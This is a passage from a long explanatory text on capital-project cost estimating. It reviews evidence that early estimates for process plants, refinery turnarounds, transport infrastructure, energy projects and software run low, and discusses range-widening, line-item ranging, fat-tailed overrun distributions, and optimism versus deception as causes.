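|---|---|---|---|---|
| P25 to P75 | 1 | 50% | 35% | 1.5 times |
| P20 to P80 | 7 | 60% | 48% | 1.3 times |
| One standard deviation either side | 6 | 65% | 30% | 2.5 times |
| P10 to P90 | 3 | 80% | 55% | 1.7 times |
| Minimum to maximum | 4 | 100% | 35% | 5.1 times |

The average of 2.4 fits the rule, but the values needed range from 1.3 to 5.1, and the groups are very small. The differences do support Braxton and Coleman's other advice, to ask for a P10 and P90 or a P20 and P80 and never for a minimum and maximum.

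Widening a range also leaves its centre unchanged. If the 20 professionals who estimated the 2,400-hour project had multiplied their ranges by 2.5, the number of hits would have risen only from two to seven. The project manager's range of 268 to 332 hours would have become 220 to 380, still centred on 300. Braxton and Coleman therefore treat low estimates as a separate fault and recommend a further adjustment for them.

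### Line-item ranging, step by step

Line-item ranging, also called estimate ranging, asks experts for many small ranges instead of one large one. The usual procedure is:

1. The estimator divides the base estimate into lines, such as pumps, piping, concrete and engineering hours.
2. The project team agrees a low, a likely and a high value for each line.
3. The analyst gives each line a distribution, often a triangle, and states how far the lines tend to move together.
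4. A computer draws one value at random for every line, adds them up and records the total. It repeats this thousands of times.
5. The analyst sorts the totals and sets the contingency from the chosen percentile.

The third step decides most of the result. Suppose an estimate has n equal lines, each with a standard deviation s, and the correlation between any two lines is r. A correlation of 0 means that the lines vary independently, and 1 means that they rise and fall together. The standard deviation of the total, as a percentage, is

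s × √((1 + (n − 1) × r) / n)

If an estimate has 100 cost lines of equal size, each with a standard deviation of 15%, the total has a standard deviation of 1.5% when the lines are uncorrelated and 8.3% when each pair has a correlation of 0.3.

| Number of lines | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.7% | 9.1% | 12.0% |
| 100 | 1.5% | 8.3% | 11.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 8.2% | 11.6% |

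If cost lines are treated as independent, an estimator can cut the calculated uncertainty by two-thirds just by splitting each line into ten, without learning anything about the plant. On the solvent plant's $160m base estimate, 100 independent lines give an 80% interval of about ±$3m, while a correlation of 0.3 between the lines gives ±$17m. The lines of a real plant are correlated, because a tight labour market or a late design raises the cost of nearly all of them. But 100 lines make 4,950 pairs, most of which nobody has data for, and it is easy to leave the software's correlations at zero.

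If the team's ranges are also too narrow, by the factor of 2.5 that Braxton and Coleman propose, each cost line should have a standard deviation of 37.5% rather than 15%. The standard deviation of the total would then be about 21% at a correlation of 0.3.

The simulation also leaves out any risk that has no line of its own, which helps explain why the consultancy IPA found contingencies of about 9% whatever a project's risks. The average of the total is the sum of the averages of the lines, so the contingency depends mainly on how lopsided the team makes its ranges. A team that habitually enters −10% and +40% around each likely value will get an average contingency of 10% for both a copy of an existing plant and an untried process. According to Hollmann, large process projects have needed about 31% on average to reach the P50. He blames the practice of ranging cost lines without linking them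 to any risk, not the simulation itself, which he recommends for other methods.

### When the method is defensible

Estimators began using estimate ranging on mainframe computers in the 1960s, and spreadsheet add-ons made it widely available in the 1980s. It remains the most common quantitative method, particularly for small projects. AACE International's *Cost Risk Analysis and Contingency Determination Using Estimate Ranging for Inherent Risks* (118R-21, 2022) makes the fullest case for keeping it. The document's main contributor, Hollmann, is a critic of the method, and the document severely restricts its use.

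The method requires an estimate of Class 3 or better and a project with minimal complexity and no new technology, which includes anything new to the company and new combinations of existing equipment. Even then, it may be used only for inherent risk, the ordinary variation in quantities, prices and productivity that is certain to occur to some degree. According to AACE International, the method can be used alone for an owner's small project, or for a contractor's bid on a simple job where the owner keeps most of the other risks. Otherwise, the analyst combines it with a separate calculation for events that may or may not happen, such as hitting rock under the foundations.

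The solvent plant's $180m funding estimate, probably Class 4, would not qualify for ranging. The $188m budget estimate might, but a process that nobody has run at twice the size could count as new technology. AACE International reports that, outside these limits, every empirical study it reviewed found that ranging failed to reproduce actual cost growth, often by large amounts. It cites a 2004 benchmarking study that called the method a disaster for funding decisions where systemic risks were significant.

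On projects that meet its conditions, AACE International expects the team's experience to substitute for data and to capture ordinary variation reliably. The software experiments give some reason to doubt this, because professionals who claimed 90% confidence still missed a third of the results on small, routine maintenance tasks. The conditions exclude projects whose main risks have no line in the estimate, but they do not widen the ranges that people give for each line. A team that uses the method on a simple project therefore still needs to compare its past ranges with the final costs of pumps, pipes and labour.

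## How far early estimates missed in process plants

Researchers need companies' own records to check estimated ranges against final costs, and chemical companies rarely share them with outsiders. Merrow, Phillips and Myers obtained such records for the RAND study of pioneer plants. The US Department of Energy commissioned the study because estimates for plants that make liquid fuel from coal and shale had risen far faster than inflation over the previous decade. RAND researchers first looked at ten energy projects and found that all ten estimates had risen sharply in constant dollars. Only four of those plants existed, too few for statistics, so the team studied chemical, oil and minerals plants with comparable processes.

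### Forty plants and 106 estimates

Merrow and colleagues persuaded 34 companies to take part, including 13 chemical companies and ten oil companies. Together, the 34 accounted for well over half of US chemical sales in 1978. Each company gathered the data at its own expense, which took about six months and $10,000 per plant. The researchers asked for some 400 items on each plant, including the main estimates, when the company made them and how much its engineers knew at the time. They received data on 58 plants, but dropped 14 because key data were missing and four more because they had no usable estimates. That left 40 plants with 106 estimates.

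The researchers then tried to remove everything an estimator could not have foreseen. They converted all costs to mid-1980 prices, and in 90 estimates they replaced the company's assumed inflation with the actual rate. They adjusted nine estimates to the capacity or product mix that the owner eventually chose. If a new regulation, a strike, bad weather or a shortage raised the cost after an estimate, they subtracted the reported increase from the final cost.

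RAND's researchers sorted the estimates into five classes, from Class 0 for the earliest to Class 4 for the latest. AACE numbers its classes in the opposite direction. The table compares the cost ratios (estimate divided by final cost) that the industry expected with the ones the researchers found.

| RAND class | When the company made the estimate | Expected ratio | Average ratio | One standard deviation either side | Estimates |
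|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Research and development | 60–140% | 49% | 27–72% | 7 |
| 1 | Before the end of project definition | 70–130% | 62% | 40–85% | 18 |
| 2 | End of project definition | 80–120% | 78% | 63–92% | 30 |
| 3 | Engineering at least 30% complete | 90–110% | 83% | 71–95% | 27 |
| 4 | Design nearly finished | 95–105% | 93% | 85–101% | 24 |

The expected ranges were rules of thumb, and writers of the time disagreed about how many estimates should fall inside them. Some implied that all should, while others expected 95%, 90% or 80%. If the ratios in each class followed a lognormal distribution with the published average and spread, only between a quarter and two-fifths of the RAND estimates fell inside the expected range, short of even the 80% standard.

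Nearly all the misses were underestimates. The 106 estimates ranged from about 10% above the plant's final cost to less than 20% of it, which means that at least one plant cost more than five times its estimate. The invented solvent plant's funded estimate of $180m was closer than most of RAND's, at 90% of the final cost of $200m. If the estimate had been 78% of the final cost, the average for RAND's Class 2, the plant would have cost $231m.

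### The average overrun was larger than the ratios suggest

The earliest estimates averaged 49% of final cost. The plants' final costs averaged more than 1/0.49, or about 2.04, times their estimates, because inverting an average ratio understates the average overrun.

Merrow and colleagues analysed overruns in early drafts but switched to the ratio because a few extremely poor estimates dominated the results. The switch was statistically reasonable, but the owners of those few plants still had to pay the overruns. The right-hand column below converts the published averages and spreads into average overruns, again assuming a lognormal distribution.

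| RAND class | Overrun found by inverting the average ratio | Approximate average overrun |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 104% | 149% |
| 1 | 61% | 83% |
| 2 | 28% | 33% |
| 3 | 20% | 23% |
| 4 | 8% | 8% |

The two columns differ most for the earliest estimates because the errors in those estimates varied most. The figures leave out the costs of strikes, new regulations and unexpected inflation, so owners' actual overruns in current dollars were higher.

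### New technology and thin definition

The RAND researchers found that new environmental and safety rules caused very little of the overruns. They and many people in the industry had expected the rules to be a major cause, because they changed quickly in the 1970s. The rules did make plants more expensive, but estimators had foreseen most of them and included their cost in the estimates.

Before the adjustments, the estimates were on average about 27% below final cost. Outside events explained only about a quarter of this shortfall. Wrong inflation forecasts and unexpected regulations each accounted for roughly a tenth of it, and strikes, weather and shortages together for about 3%. The true share may be smaller, because the companies themselves reported the cost of many of these events, and any company that wanted to excuse a poor estimate had a reason to exaggerate.

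The rest of the shortfall came from inside the projects. The researchers measured how strongly each plant feature correlated with a low cost ratio, on a scale from 0 for no relationship to −1 for a perfect one.

| Feature of the plant or estimate | Correlation with the cost ratio |
|---|---|
| Poorly known environmental requirements at the site | −0.68 |
| Little engineering done at the time of the estimate | −0.65 |
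| Share of the cost in steps never used commercially | −0.53 |
| Trouble with impurities during development | −0.41 |
| Equipment never used commercially | −0.18 |
| Technology new to the company | −0.17 |

The correlation at the bottom of the table is weak, so a company using a process for the first time did not estimate much worse if another company had already run it. Whether anyone had run the process before mattered more.

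New process steps are hard to price because engineers identify only some of the problems in advance. They do extra design work on these, and estimators add money for them. Merrow and colleagues gave examples of remarks people make afterwards, such as "Everybody knows that stuff turns into concrete," and noted that the missed problems often look obvious in retrospect.

Impurities can add cost because many plants send unreacted material back through the process. Small amounts of contaminants can build up with each pass until they corrode the equipment, which forces the designers to change the plant. The evidence on this point has a weakness, because the companies rated their difficulties after the plants had been built, and engineers who remembered a painful project may have given it a worse score.

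Poor project definition also reduced accuracy more when the technology was new. For a process still in research and development, each step down the project-definition scale lowered the ratio about 1.5 times as much as it did for a proven process. An estimator without a site survey can use the layout and flows of an earlier plant, but a new process has no earlier plant to copy.

Together with complexity and the completeness of the estimate, these features explained 83% of the variation in the ratios, and the researchers used them in an equation to predict cost growth. Adding the plant's total cost, capacity or age did not improve the equation. The Construction Industry Institute's scoring method for early estimates similarly emphasizes definition, with basic process design accounting for 25% of the score.

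### Plants missing from the RAND sample

The companies chose which plants to submit, although many gave the researchers a list to pick from. Merrow and colleagues asked for plants with some new technology, preferred those that handled solids or liquids, and told companies not to choose a plant solely because its cost or output had been far from expectations. The sample is therefore more innovative than the industry as a whole, and its average ratios probably make ordinary plants look worse than they were.

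Other gaps work in the opposite direction, tending to make early estimates look more accurate than they were. The sample contains only finished plants, so if a company abandoned a project because its estimate doubled during design, the early estimate, probably one of the worst, would be missing from the data. Firms with poor archives could not take part, and they may well have estimated less carefully than firms with good ones. Ten of the 43 plants with production records were still making less than half their design output in the second six months after start-up. If their owners later paid for major repairs, the recorded final costs may not include that spending.

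Class 0, the earliest class, has only seven estimates, so its average is also uncertain. The average for all plants of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to 70%, compared with 90% to 96% for Class 4. The classes contain different plants, so some of the apparent improvement from one class to the next may come from the change of plants rather than from better information.

Nobody outside the project can easily settle these questions, because the researchers had promised confidentiality and could not publish anything that might identify a plant, including a simple graph of individual results.

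### Large projects overrun and small ones do not

Three decades later, ordinary large projects also cost much more than their owners had approved. In the distribution Hollmann published in 2014, the 80% interval ran from about 10% below the funded budget to 70% above it.

He gives 21% as the typical overrun, but calls it the average in one place and the median in another. His other figures fit the median better. A skewed distribution with a P10 of −10%, a P90 of +70% and a median of 21% would have an average of about 27%. His contingency figures also fit a median of 21%. Companies usually allowed 5–10%, but he says they needed 31% to reach the P50, which is the median. With a base estimate of $100m and a contingency of $8m, a 21% overrun takes the cost from $108m to $131m, which is 31% above the base. A company that funds many such projects should therefore expect to overspend by more than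 21% in total.

The median RAND pioneer plant cost about 31% more than its Class 2 estimate, by the same lognormal calculation. The comparison with Hollmann's figures is rough, because he combined his own research with that of others and does not describe how the projects were selected. Still, it suggests that large projects overrun even when they are not novel, and that novel ones overrun more.

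The pattern is different for small projects run by the staff of an existing plant. In an example from one American company, the typical project finished slightly under budget. The low costs reflect generous allowances in the estimates, not greater skill at prediction. The range was still wide because a small project has fewer cost items, so overruns on some are less likely to balance savings on others.

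The people who publish these figures often sell services meant to address the problem, which gives them a reason to make ordinary estimating look bad. Hollmann owns a consultancy that analyses project risk, and Merrow founded one after the RAND study. Hollmann's 2012 review was partly a call to action. It drew on Merrow, on the cost engineer John Hackney, who had been a consultant to the RAND study, and on Bent Flyvbjerg, known for his research on public projects. In it, Hollmann accused many cost engineers of serving managers' "sometimes willful biases" and compared those who use sound methods to Cassandra, the prophet nobody believed. But the RAND researchers found the same pattern, and they did their study for the government before Merrow had a consultancy to promote.

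### Dams and maintenance shutdowns

Hydropower provides a check from an industry with older technology. Hollmann, Bali and colleagues (2014) collected estimates and final costs for 24 Canadian projects completed between 1974 and 2014. The projects cost from C$50m to C$3.6bn and included new dams and power stations and work on existing ones. The participants wanted to understand their own projects better and to test AACE's curves for hydropower, which show the accuracy range narrowing as the design advances.

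A study of 24 projects found that the ranges in AACE's curves were too narrow. The companies had also set their contingencies too low, so final costs were much higher than the curves implied. Both faults were similar to those in the process industries. The result is more credible because the companies had little to gain from reporting that they had underfunded their own projects. However, 24 projects is a small sample for estimating the P90, because the two or three largest overruns decide where it falls.

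Refineries have a similar record even when they build almost nothing new. Every four to six years a refinery stops production for several weeks for a turnaround, when workers inspect, clean and repair equipment they cannot reach while it is running. Lawrence reports in *Cost estimating for turnarounds* that 83% of participants at a 2011 conference said their budget was meant to be a ±10% estimate. The rest said it was a figure they should not exceed, and nobody chose ±30%.

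Lawrence (2012), in *Analysis yields turnaround benchmarks for allowance, contingency*, reported that a sample of turnarounds overran their budgets by 16% on average, with results from 27% below that average to 43% above it. Relative to budget, the range was about −11% to +59%, close to Hollmann's range for large projects. Lawrence worked at the time for a consultancy that keeps records of hundreds of turnarounds.

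A turnaround uses familiar technology, but the team doesn't know the condition of the equipment in advance. It agrees on a list of work about nine months before the shutdown. Some equipment then breaks down before the shutdown, and workers find other damage only when they open a vessel. Teams set aside about 9% of the base cost for such surprises but spent 13–20%. The amounts they spent varied much more than the amounts they set aside, so Lawrence suspected that teams had a percentage in mind and gave too little attention to the risks of the particular job.

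He also noticed that teams able to separate their allowances from their other costs overran by less than teams that could not. This supports the suspicion that studies such as RAND's, which cover only companies that keep good records, make the industry look better than it is.

Turnarounds overrun more when companies add construction to the repairs. Digital Refining's *Integrating capital work into turnarounds* divides a worldwide sample into four groups by the share of working hours spent on new projects, and both the average overrun and the spread of results grew with that share. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Study measures effect of leading indicators on plant turnarounds*, turnarounds with high inherent risks, from features such as complexity and crowded equipment, overran by an average of 33%.

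Digital Refining's *Benchmarking and optimising maintenance for turnarounds* reports that more than two-thirds of turnarounds either ran 10% over plan on cost and schedule or had an unplanned stoppage after restarting. People often quote this as an overrun rate. Reliamag's *Turnaround Cost Overrun Statistics*, which traces such figures to their sources, warns that most of these citations leave out the stoppages. A turnaround that finished under budget counts towards the two-thirds if the plant later had an unplanned stoppage, so the figure does not show how many cost estimates were wrong.

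Lawrence, in *Improving Cost Estimating for Maintenance Turnarounds*, calls a set of estimates accurate if the average estimate matches the average final cost, and precise if the claimed range, however wide, matches the actual spread. Turnaround estimates were neither accurate nor precise. EnergyNow (2021) reported that AACE had issued a guideline for estimating turnarounds, with Lawrence as its main contributor and Hollmann and Dysert among the others, so several of the critics also help write the standards.

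### Whether AACE's ranges hold

Lawrence's distinction also helps to test AACE's ranges, because a range can be wrong in its centre or in its width. AACE's ranges assume that an estimate includes enough contingency to reach the P50, but most of the estimates in these studies did not.

The table shows each 80% interval relative to the company's estimate, and the last column shows it relative to a corrected estimate, raised by the median overrun for its group. The RAND intervals again assume a lognormal distribution, and RAND's classes only approximately match AACE's.

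| Estimates | AACE's widest range | From the estimate as made | From the corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND Class 0 | −50% to +100% (Class 5) | +27% to +299% | −44% to +77% |
| RAND Class 1 | −50% to +100% (Class 5) | +9% to +173% | −37% to +58% |
| RAND Class 2 | −30% to +50% (Class 4) | +2% to +67% | −22% to +28% |
| RAND Class 3 | −20% to +30% (Class 3) | +1% to +46% | −17% to +20% |
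| RAND Class 4 | −15% to +20% (Class 2) | −3% to +20% | −10% to +12% |
| Hollmann's large projects | −30% to +50% (Class 4) | −10% to +70% | −26% to +40% |

Every interval except the one for RAND's Class 4 extends beyond AACE's widest range when measured from the original estimates. After the correction, all six fit inside. If RAND's Classes 2 and 3 were matched with the next stricter AACE class, their low ends would fall about two points outside, which is well within the uncertainty of such small samples.

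The actual range for large projects, −10% to +70%, is as wide as AACE's widest Class 4 range, −30% to +50%, but lies 20 percentage points higher. The main fault for these projects was therefore too little contingency, not too narrow a range. Hollmann calls the actual range much wider than AACE's, but he compares it with −15% to +50%, which combines AACE's low limit closest to zero with its highest high limit.

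The agreement on width is not independent confirmation. AACE probably knew of results like RAND's when it set the ranges, since the copy of its scheme published by CanadaBuys cites research on systemic risks. The Canadian hydropower study tested AACE's curves against separate projects and found the width wrong there too.

For a large plant with familiar technology, AACE's Class 4 range is therefore usable if the owner funds the project at a realistic P50. By Hollmann's figures, that requires a contingency of about 31% instead of the usual 5–10%. With the usual contingency, roughly one project in five would overrun by more than 50%, whereas AACE's widest range allows for one in ten. For small projects at existing plants, the typical estimate needs no upward correction, though this may be because owners inflate their budgets.

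The size of the correction for a novel plant is uncertain. RAND's Class 2 estimates had to be raised by about 31% to reach the median final cost, but the sample ranged from nearly standard plants to entirely new processes. The same correction would have raised the solvent plant's $180m estimate to about $235m, far above its final cost of $200m. An owner who adds nothing will probably underfund a new process, but adding the average for all pioneer plants may overfund a simple enlargement of an old one.

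## How far estimates miss in public works, energy and software

Governments publish some of their cost records, so researchers have been able to study many more public works than chemical plants. Almost all of these researchers found that final costs tended to exceed estimates. The average overruns they report range from about 1% to several hundred per cent, largely because they measured from different estimates.

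### Railways, roads, bridges and tunnels

The best-known figures come from *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* by Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002). They compared the estimated and final construction costs, in constant prices, of 258 transport projects in 20 countries, worth $90bn in total. Their baseline was the estimate that decision-makers had when they approved construction. If that was unavailable, they used the closest estimate they could find, usually a later one, which makes the overrun look smaller.

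| Type of project | Average overrun | Standard deviation (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Railways | 45% | 38 |
| Bridges and tunnels | 34% | 62 |
| Roads | 20% | 30 |
| All 258 projects | 28% | 39 |

Final cost exceeded the estimate in 86% of the projects, so the approval figures were in effect P14 estimates, which have a 14% chance of not being exceeded. The difference in average overrun between railways and roads was statistically significant, but overruns on bridges and tunnels varied too much to show whether their average differed from the other two. Railways in ten developing countries and Japan overran by 65% on average, compared with 34% in Europe and 41% in North America. The researchers found no sign that estimates had improved over 70 years.

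*Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues, 2018) reports that larger samples of 806 and 2,062 projects gave similar results. Both include the original 258 projects, which accounts for some of the agreement. None of the samples was random, because the researchers took every project with usable data. They believe this makes their figures too low, since managers whose projects went badly have a reason to withhold the records. The figures could also be too high, because failed projects attract auditors, who leave good records.

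### One opera house and two overruns

The size of an overrun depends on which estimate it is measured from, as the Oslo opera house shows. *Early Underestimation of Costs* (Welde, 2014) followed the opera house and 11 other large Norwegian projects from the first proposal onwards. Planning the opera house took 13 years and building it took six. The estimate rose by NOK 2,807m before the decision to build, from NOK 1,252m to NOK 4,059m. The cost rose by another NOK 689m afterwards, to NOK 4,748m.

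| Starting figure | Amount | Overrun at a final cost of NOK 4,748m |
|---|---|---|
| First estimate | NOK 1,252m | 279% |
| Estimate at the decision to build | NOK 4,059m | 17% |

The 17% is the fairer measure of how well the builders kept to their budget, but the 279% matters more to anyone who used the first estimate to decide whether to build an opera house or something else.

Whether a project shows an overrun or a saving can depend on which estimate the final cost is compared with. In the same study, a new railway between Sandvika and Asker cost 19% less than the approved figure but about 91% more than the first estimate. The Suez Canal, completed in 1869, cost 20 times its earliest estimate and three times the estimate from the year before construction began, according to Flyvbjerg and colleagues.

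The size of an overrun also changes if it is measured from the contract price. For example, a road agency might announce a road at $650m, later approve a budget of $1,000m, and sign a contract for $800m, keeping the other $200m as contingency. If extra work raises the contractor's bill to $920m and the agency has no other costs, the road has overrun its first public figure by 42% and its contract by 15%, but has finished 8% under the approved budget. *Cost Escalation in Road Construction Contracts*, a Norwegian study, also points out that a project can stay within its budget while its contracts overrun, provided the contingency is large enough.

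### Growth before formal approval

In constant kroner, the estimates for 11 of Welde's 12 projects more than doubled during planning. He chose the projects to explain dramatic increases, so they don't show what is normal. Ordinary Norwegian roads give a better idea, and *Kostnadskontroll i prosjekters tidligfase* (Welde, Aass and Haaskjold, 2025, on cost control in the early phase of projects) summarises an earlier study of them.

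| Starting estimate | Roads | Average overrun at completion |
|---|---|---|
| First mention in parliament | 15 | 53% |
| Inclusion in the National Transport Plan | 21 | 38% |
| Approved budget | 31 | 1% |

The three groups contain different numbers of roads, so part of the contrast may come from which roads are in each. But other studies found the same pattern. Welde, Odeck and Saxebol put the average growth in Norwegian road estimates before approval at 30–50%, with a negligible overrun afterwards. Eliasson's *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects* (2024) tracked every project in Sweden's national investment plans from 2010 to 2022. The estimates grew considerably during planning, but the estimates at the final decision were close to the final costs on average. An earlier version of the study put the growth before the decision at 69% and the change during construction at 1%.

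The first figure announced for a road is often an order-of-magnitude estimate, so these studies test such estimates directly. An average overrun of 53% falls within AACE's widest Class 5 range of −50% to +100%. But AACE measures that range from a P50, and final costs spread that widely should average only about 16% above it. The early road estimates were therefore biased low as well as uncertain.

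Since 2000, Norway has had outside consultants check the estimates for large state projects before parliament votes on them, and since 2006 they have also checked the earlier choice of concept. A study of 27 projects that passed both checks found that estimates still rose by 43% in constant prices between the concept check and the check before the vote. The rise was about 200% when measured from the start of the projects. In 2017 the government added a cost target for the planning phase and a log in which agencies must record every change.

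These measures seem to have helped. In 20 road, rail, building and IT projects, Welde and colleagues found that estimates at the end of planning averaged only 3% above the target. The government sets the target after choosing the concept, so the 3% excludes any growth before then. In another study, of 12 recent projects, estimates fell by 3% on average between the two checks, but several of the projects had become smaller, which makes the early estimates look better than they were.

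Early growth in cost estimates matters because governments choose between projects at this stage. Andersen, Samset and Welde (2016) argue in *Low estimates* that underestimation at the start can lead a government to select an inferior project. By the time of formal approval it may be too late to reconsider. Welde thinks a project can gather so much momentum that decision-makers will approve it even at three times the first estimate. In the presentation *Cost Escalation before the Formal Decision to Build*, Welde (2018) compared two successive Norwegian transport plans and found that the estimates for 38 road and rail projects had risen by 49% on average from one to the next. The government expressed concern, but planning continued.

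### The dispute over the starting estimate

*Debunking fake news in a post-truth era* (Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui, 2018) attacked the transport figures, and an angry exchange followed over which estimate overruns should be measured from. Its best argument is that governments approve projects at different stages, and no international standard sets how detailed the estimate must be. An approval may rest on anything from a rough outline to a nearly finished design, so an average overrun of 28% mixes errors of different kinds. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui would measure from the budget at contracting, and they think an earlier starting point inflates the overrun.

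In their reply, Flyvbjerg and colleagues accepted that no such standard exists, and that the contract is the right starting point for judging a contractor. But they were asking whether the people who approved a project knew what it would cost, and a budget produced after approval cannot have informed that decision. They added that governments often commit to a project well before the formal decision, and that overruns measured from that earlier commitment are usually larger.

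The Norwegian and Swedish figures partly support both sides. Estimates at formal approval were almost unbiased in these countries but 28% too low on average in the international sample, so formal approval does not reflect the same level of knowledge in every country. But an analyst who measured Norwegian projects from approval or later would miss nearly all the cost growth and conclude that the early estimates had been sound.

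Measuring from a later starting point does not always remove the overruns. Flyvbjerg and colleagues point out that Love's own study of 58 Australian transport projects measured from the contract, and 55 of them still overran. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui had cited five studies of American state highways as larger and more reliable than the international 2002 sample. Those studies also measured from the contract, and their projects cost between $1m and $5m on average, compared with $349m in the 2002 sample. Two of the studies deliberately picked projects with overruns. The five studies therefore provide little evidence about how far large projects overrun the estimates made at approval.

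Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019) continued the argument in *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era*. They contend that the evidence for the planning fallacy, the tendency of planners to underestimate the time and cost of their own projects, rests on flawed methods.

### What a fat tail does to an average

The two sides also disagreed about a 2016 study by the Grattan Institute, an Australian think tank. The study found that most Australian transport projects finished close to their announced costs, and Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui cited this against the claim that nine projects in ten overrun. The median overrun was zero, but the average was 24%. Only 34% of the projects in the main dataset overran, so those that did must have overrun by at least 71% on average.

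A distribution has a fat tail when extreme results are much more common than in a bell curve with the same average and spread. Leaving out the most extreme tenth of the results on one side shifts a bell curve's average only modestly, but when the tail is fat, a few projects can account for most of the average. The Grattan researchers removed 56 of the 542 projects in their main dataset because those projects had larger overruns than any in a smaller set the researchers had collected by hand. If, for illustration, each of the 56 had cost three times its estimate, putting them back would raise the average overrun from 24% to about 42%, while the median would stay at zero.

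Removing such projects makes sense only if their figures are wrong. Flyvbjerg and colleagues doubt that measurement errors could account for more than a tenth of the records, and compare the exclusion to designing earthquake-proof buildings without considering the biggest earthquakes. The Grattan researchers also assumed no early overrun in the 68% of projects that lacked early cost data, and warned that this could understate overruns. Of the 51 projects they checked by hand, 65% overran, and the average overrun was 52%.

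The pattern is similar in Sweden. Eliasson (2023), in *Cost overruns in Swedish infrastructure projects*, compared successive national plans and found that the most common change in a project's estimate was close to zero, but that estimates rose by 20–30% on average during planning. Someone who followed only a few projects might well see no growth and conclude that the estimates were reliable.

Fat tails also make a standard deviation less informative. If overruns on the 258 transport projects had followed a bell curve with the same average and spread, 24% of the projects would have finished at or below their estimates, but only 14% did. A range of one standard deviation either side of the average would therefore exaggerate an owner's chance of a saving and give little idea of how bad the worst cases can be.

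### Power stations, dams and grids

The newest large dataset on energy projects, from a 2025 study by Benjamin Sovacool and Hanee Ryu of Boston University, covers 662 projects built between 1936 and 2024 in 83 countries. Hurley, writing for the university, reports that more than 60% ran over budget. Construction cost 40% more than expected on average and took almost two years longer than planned.

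Average cost overruns differ greatly between technologies. Nuclear plants overran by 102.5% on average, or $1.56bn each. Solar farms and transmission lines did best, often finishing early or under budget, and wind farms also did well. Hydrogen plants, carbon capture and gas-fired power stations had significant overruns.

According to Power Magazine, the 662 projects cost $1.358tn in total against budgets of $812bn, an overrun of about two-thirds. The average project overran by 40.6%. The total gives more weight to projects with large budgets, so those projects must have overrun by more. Sovacool and Ryu found that the risk of an overrun rose markedly above 1,561 megawatts, about the size of one very large reactor.

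Sovacool, Gilbert and Nugent found a higher mean overrun, 66.3%, in an earlier dataset of 401 projects, reported in *An international comparative assessment of construction cost overruns for electricity infrastructure*. If the new dataset contains all of the old one with the same overruns, the 261 added projects overran by about 1% on average. An average for "energy projects" therefore depends heavily on which projects the researchers could find, and figures for dams are more useful to someone planning a dam.

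In the earlier data, the effect of size also varied by type of project. Grist's *Wind and solar are much less financially risky than other power projects* summarises a statistical test by Sovacool and colleagues, which found that larger dams were more likely to overrun and overran by more. Nuclear plants overran at any size. Among thermal power stations, wind and solar farms and transmission lines, larger projects had smaller overruns.

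### Software

In 1994 the Standish Group, an American consultancy, published a badly defined average of 189% for the cost of software projects that had run over. Some writers took this to mean an overrun of 189%, and others took it to mean that projects cost 189% of their estimates, which is an overrun of 89%. Jørgensen and Moløkken compared the figure with those in other surveys, which typically reported average overruns of 30–40%, and suspected that the way Standish gathered its cases had favoured failures. Jørgensen also suspected that most such surveys leave unclear what kind of estimate they measured from, so the lower figures need care too.

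### Why the estimates are usually too low

If estimators made only random mistakes, they would estimate too high about as often as too low. Flyvbjerg and colleagues tested this explanation on the 258 transport projects and rejected it, because random mistakes would produce a result as lopsided as theirs less than once in a thousand times. The low estimates could still be honest, since an estimator who prices only the items that people have thought of will usually be too low. The researchers answer that nobody can predict which problems a tunnel will meet, but past tunnels show that some will occur and roughly what they cost, so an honest estimate should allow for them.

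In 2002 Flyvbjerg and his co-authors rejected optimism as the main cause of underestimated costs. They thought it unlikely that a whole profession would fool itself for 70 years without learning, and concluded that lying was the best explanation. But people learn from results only if they see them. The planner who prices a railway may have changed jobs long before it opens, and even software professionals with tasks lasting a few hours stayed overconfident until someone showed them their results. By 2018 Flyvbjerg and a larger group of co-authors called delusion and deception complementary explanations.

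The direct evidence of deception comes from interviews. Martin Wachs, an American planning scholar, interviewed people who had worked on forecasts for public transport. Many told him they had had to "cook" their figures until their superiors were satisfied. One planner had repeatedly lowered the cost forecast and raised the passenger forecast for a local politician competing for a federal grant. When the line cost more and carried fewer people than forecast, the politician blamed the staff. Flyvbjerg and colleagues heard similar accounts from planners they interviewed more than a decade later. One said that planners often know the budget is too low, but that high costs reduce the chance of national funding.

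Interviews like these show that deception happens but not how common it is, and Wachs called most of his evidence circumstantial. Welde looked for the causes of cost growth in 12 Norwegian projects and found underestimated risks in nine but deliberate underestimation of cost in only one. He also found that promoters had strategically split four projects into parts and enlarged four. These counts are probably too low, because few people leave written evidence that they misled a government.

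Norway's outside checks offer a better way to tell bias from random error. Odeck, Welde and Volden (2015) found that the checks reduced overruns but did not make the authorities' own estimates more accurate, as the authorities began to overestimate systematically. Better information would have made the errors smaller, but instead they changed direction. The authorities could evidently have raised their figures earlier, and did so once they expected someone to examine them. This suggests that incentives or attitudes caused much of the earlier underestimation, though it does not show whether the authorities had been lying or merely hopeful. The later overestimates may also be padding, which managers add when they expect to answer for an overrun.

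Differences between project types also fit this explanation. Most American highway money reaches the states by formula, while railways and large bridges often have to win votes or grants. Flyvbjerg and colleagues speculate that this is why road estimates are less biased. But railways and tunnels are also more complicated to build than roads, which could also explain the difference.

#### Scope growth

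Many people in the industry blame changes to the project. The Rogfast road tunnel under the sea in western Norway is an extreme case. Its estimate rose in real terms from NOK 3.4bn in 2002 to NOK 16.8bn in 2017, before construction was approved. During those years the planners made the tunnel 20% longer and 10% deeper, replaced the single two-lane tube with two tubes and four lanes in total, and added surface roads. Construction prices also rose much faster than consumer prices. The 2002 estimate was therefore largely for a different tunnel, though Welde thinks many of the original assumptions were probably unrealistic.

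The evidence on scope growth is mixed. The Grattan researchers attributed only 11% of cost increases in Australia to scope changes, and the rest to underestimation connected with politicians announcing projects too early. In the Norwegian change logs, the largest cause of growth was what agencies call maturation, as engineers worked out what the project required, while new demands from outside were a marginal cause. According to Eliasson, Sweden's transport administration seldom weighed the cost of added scope against its benefits.

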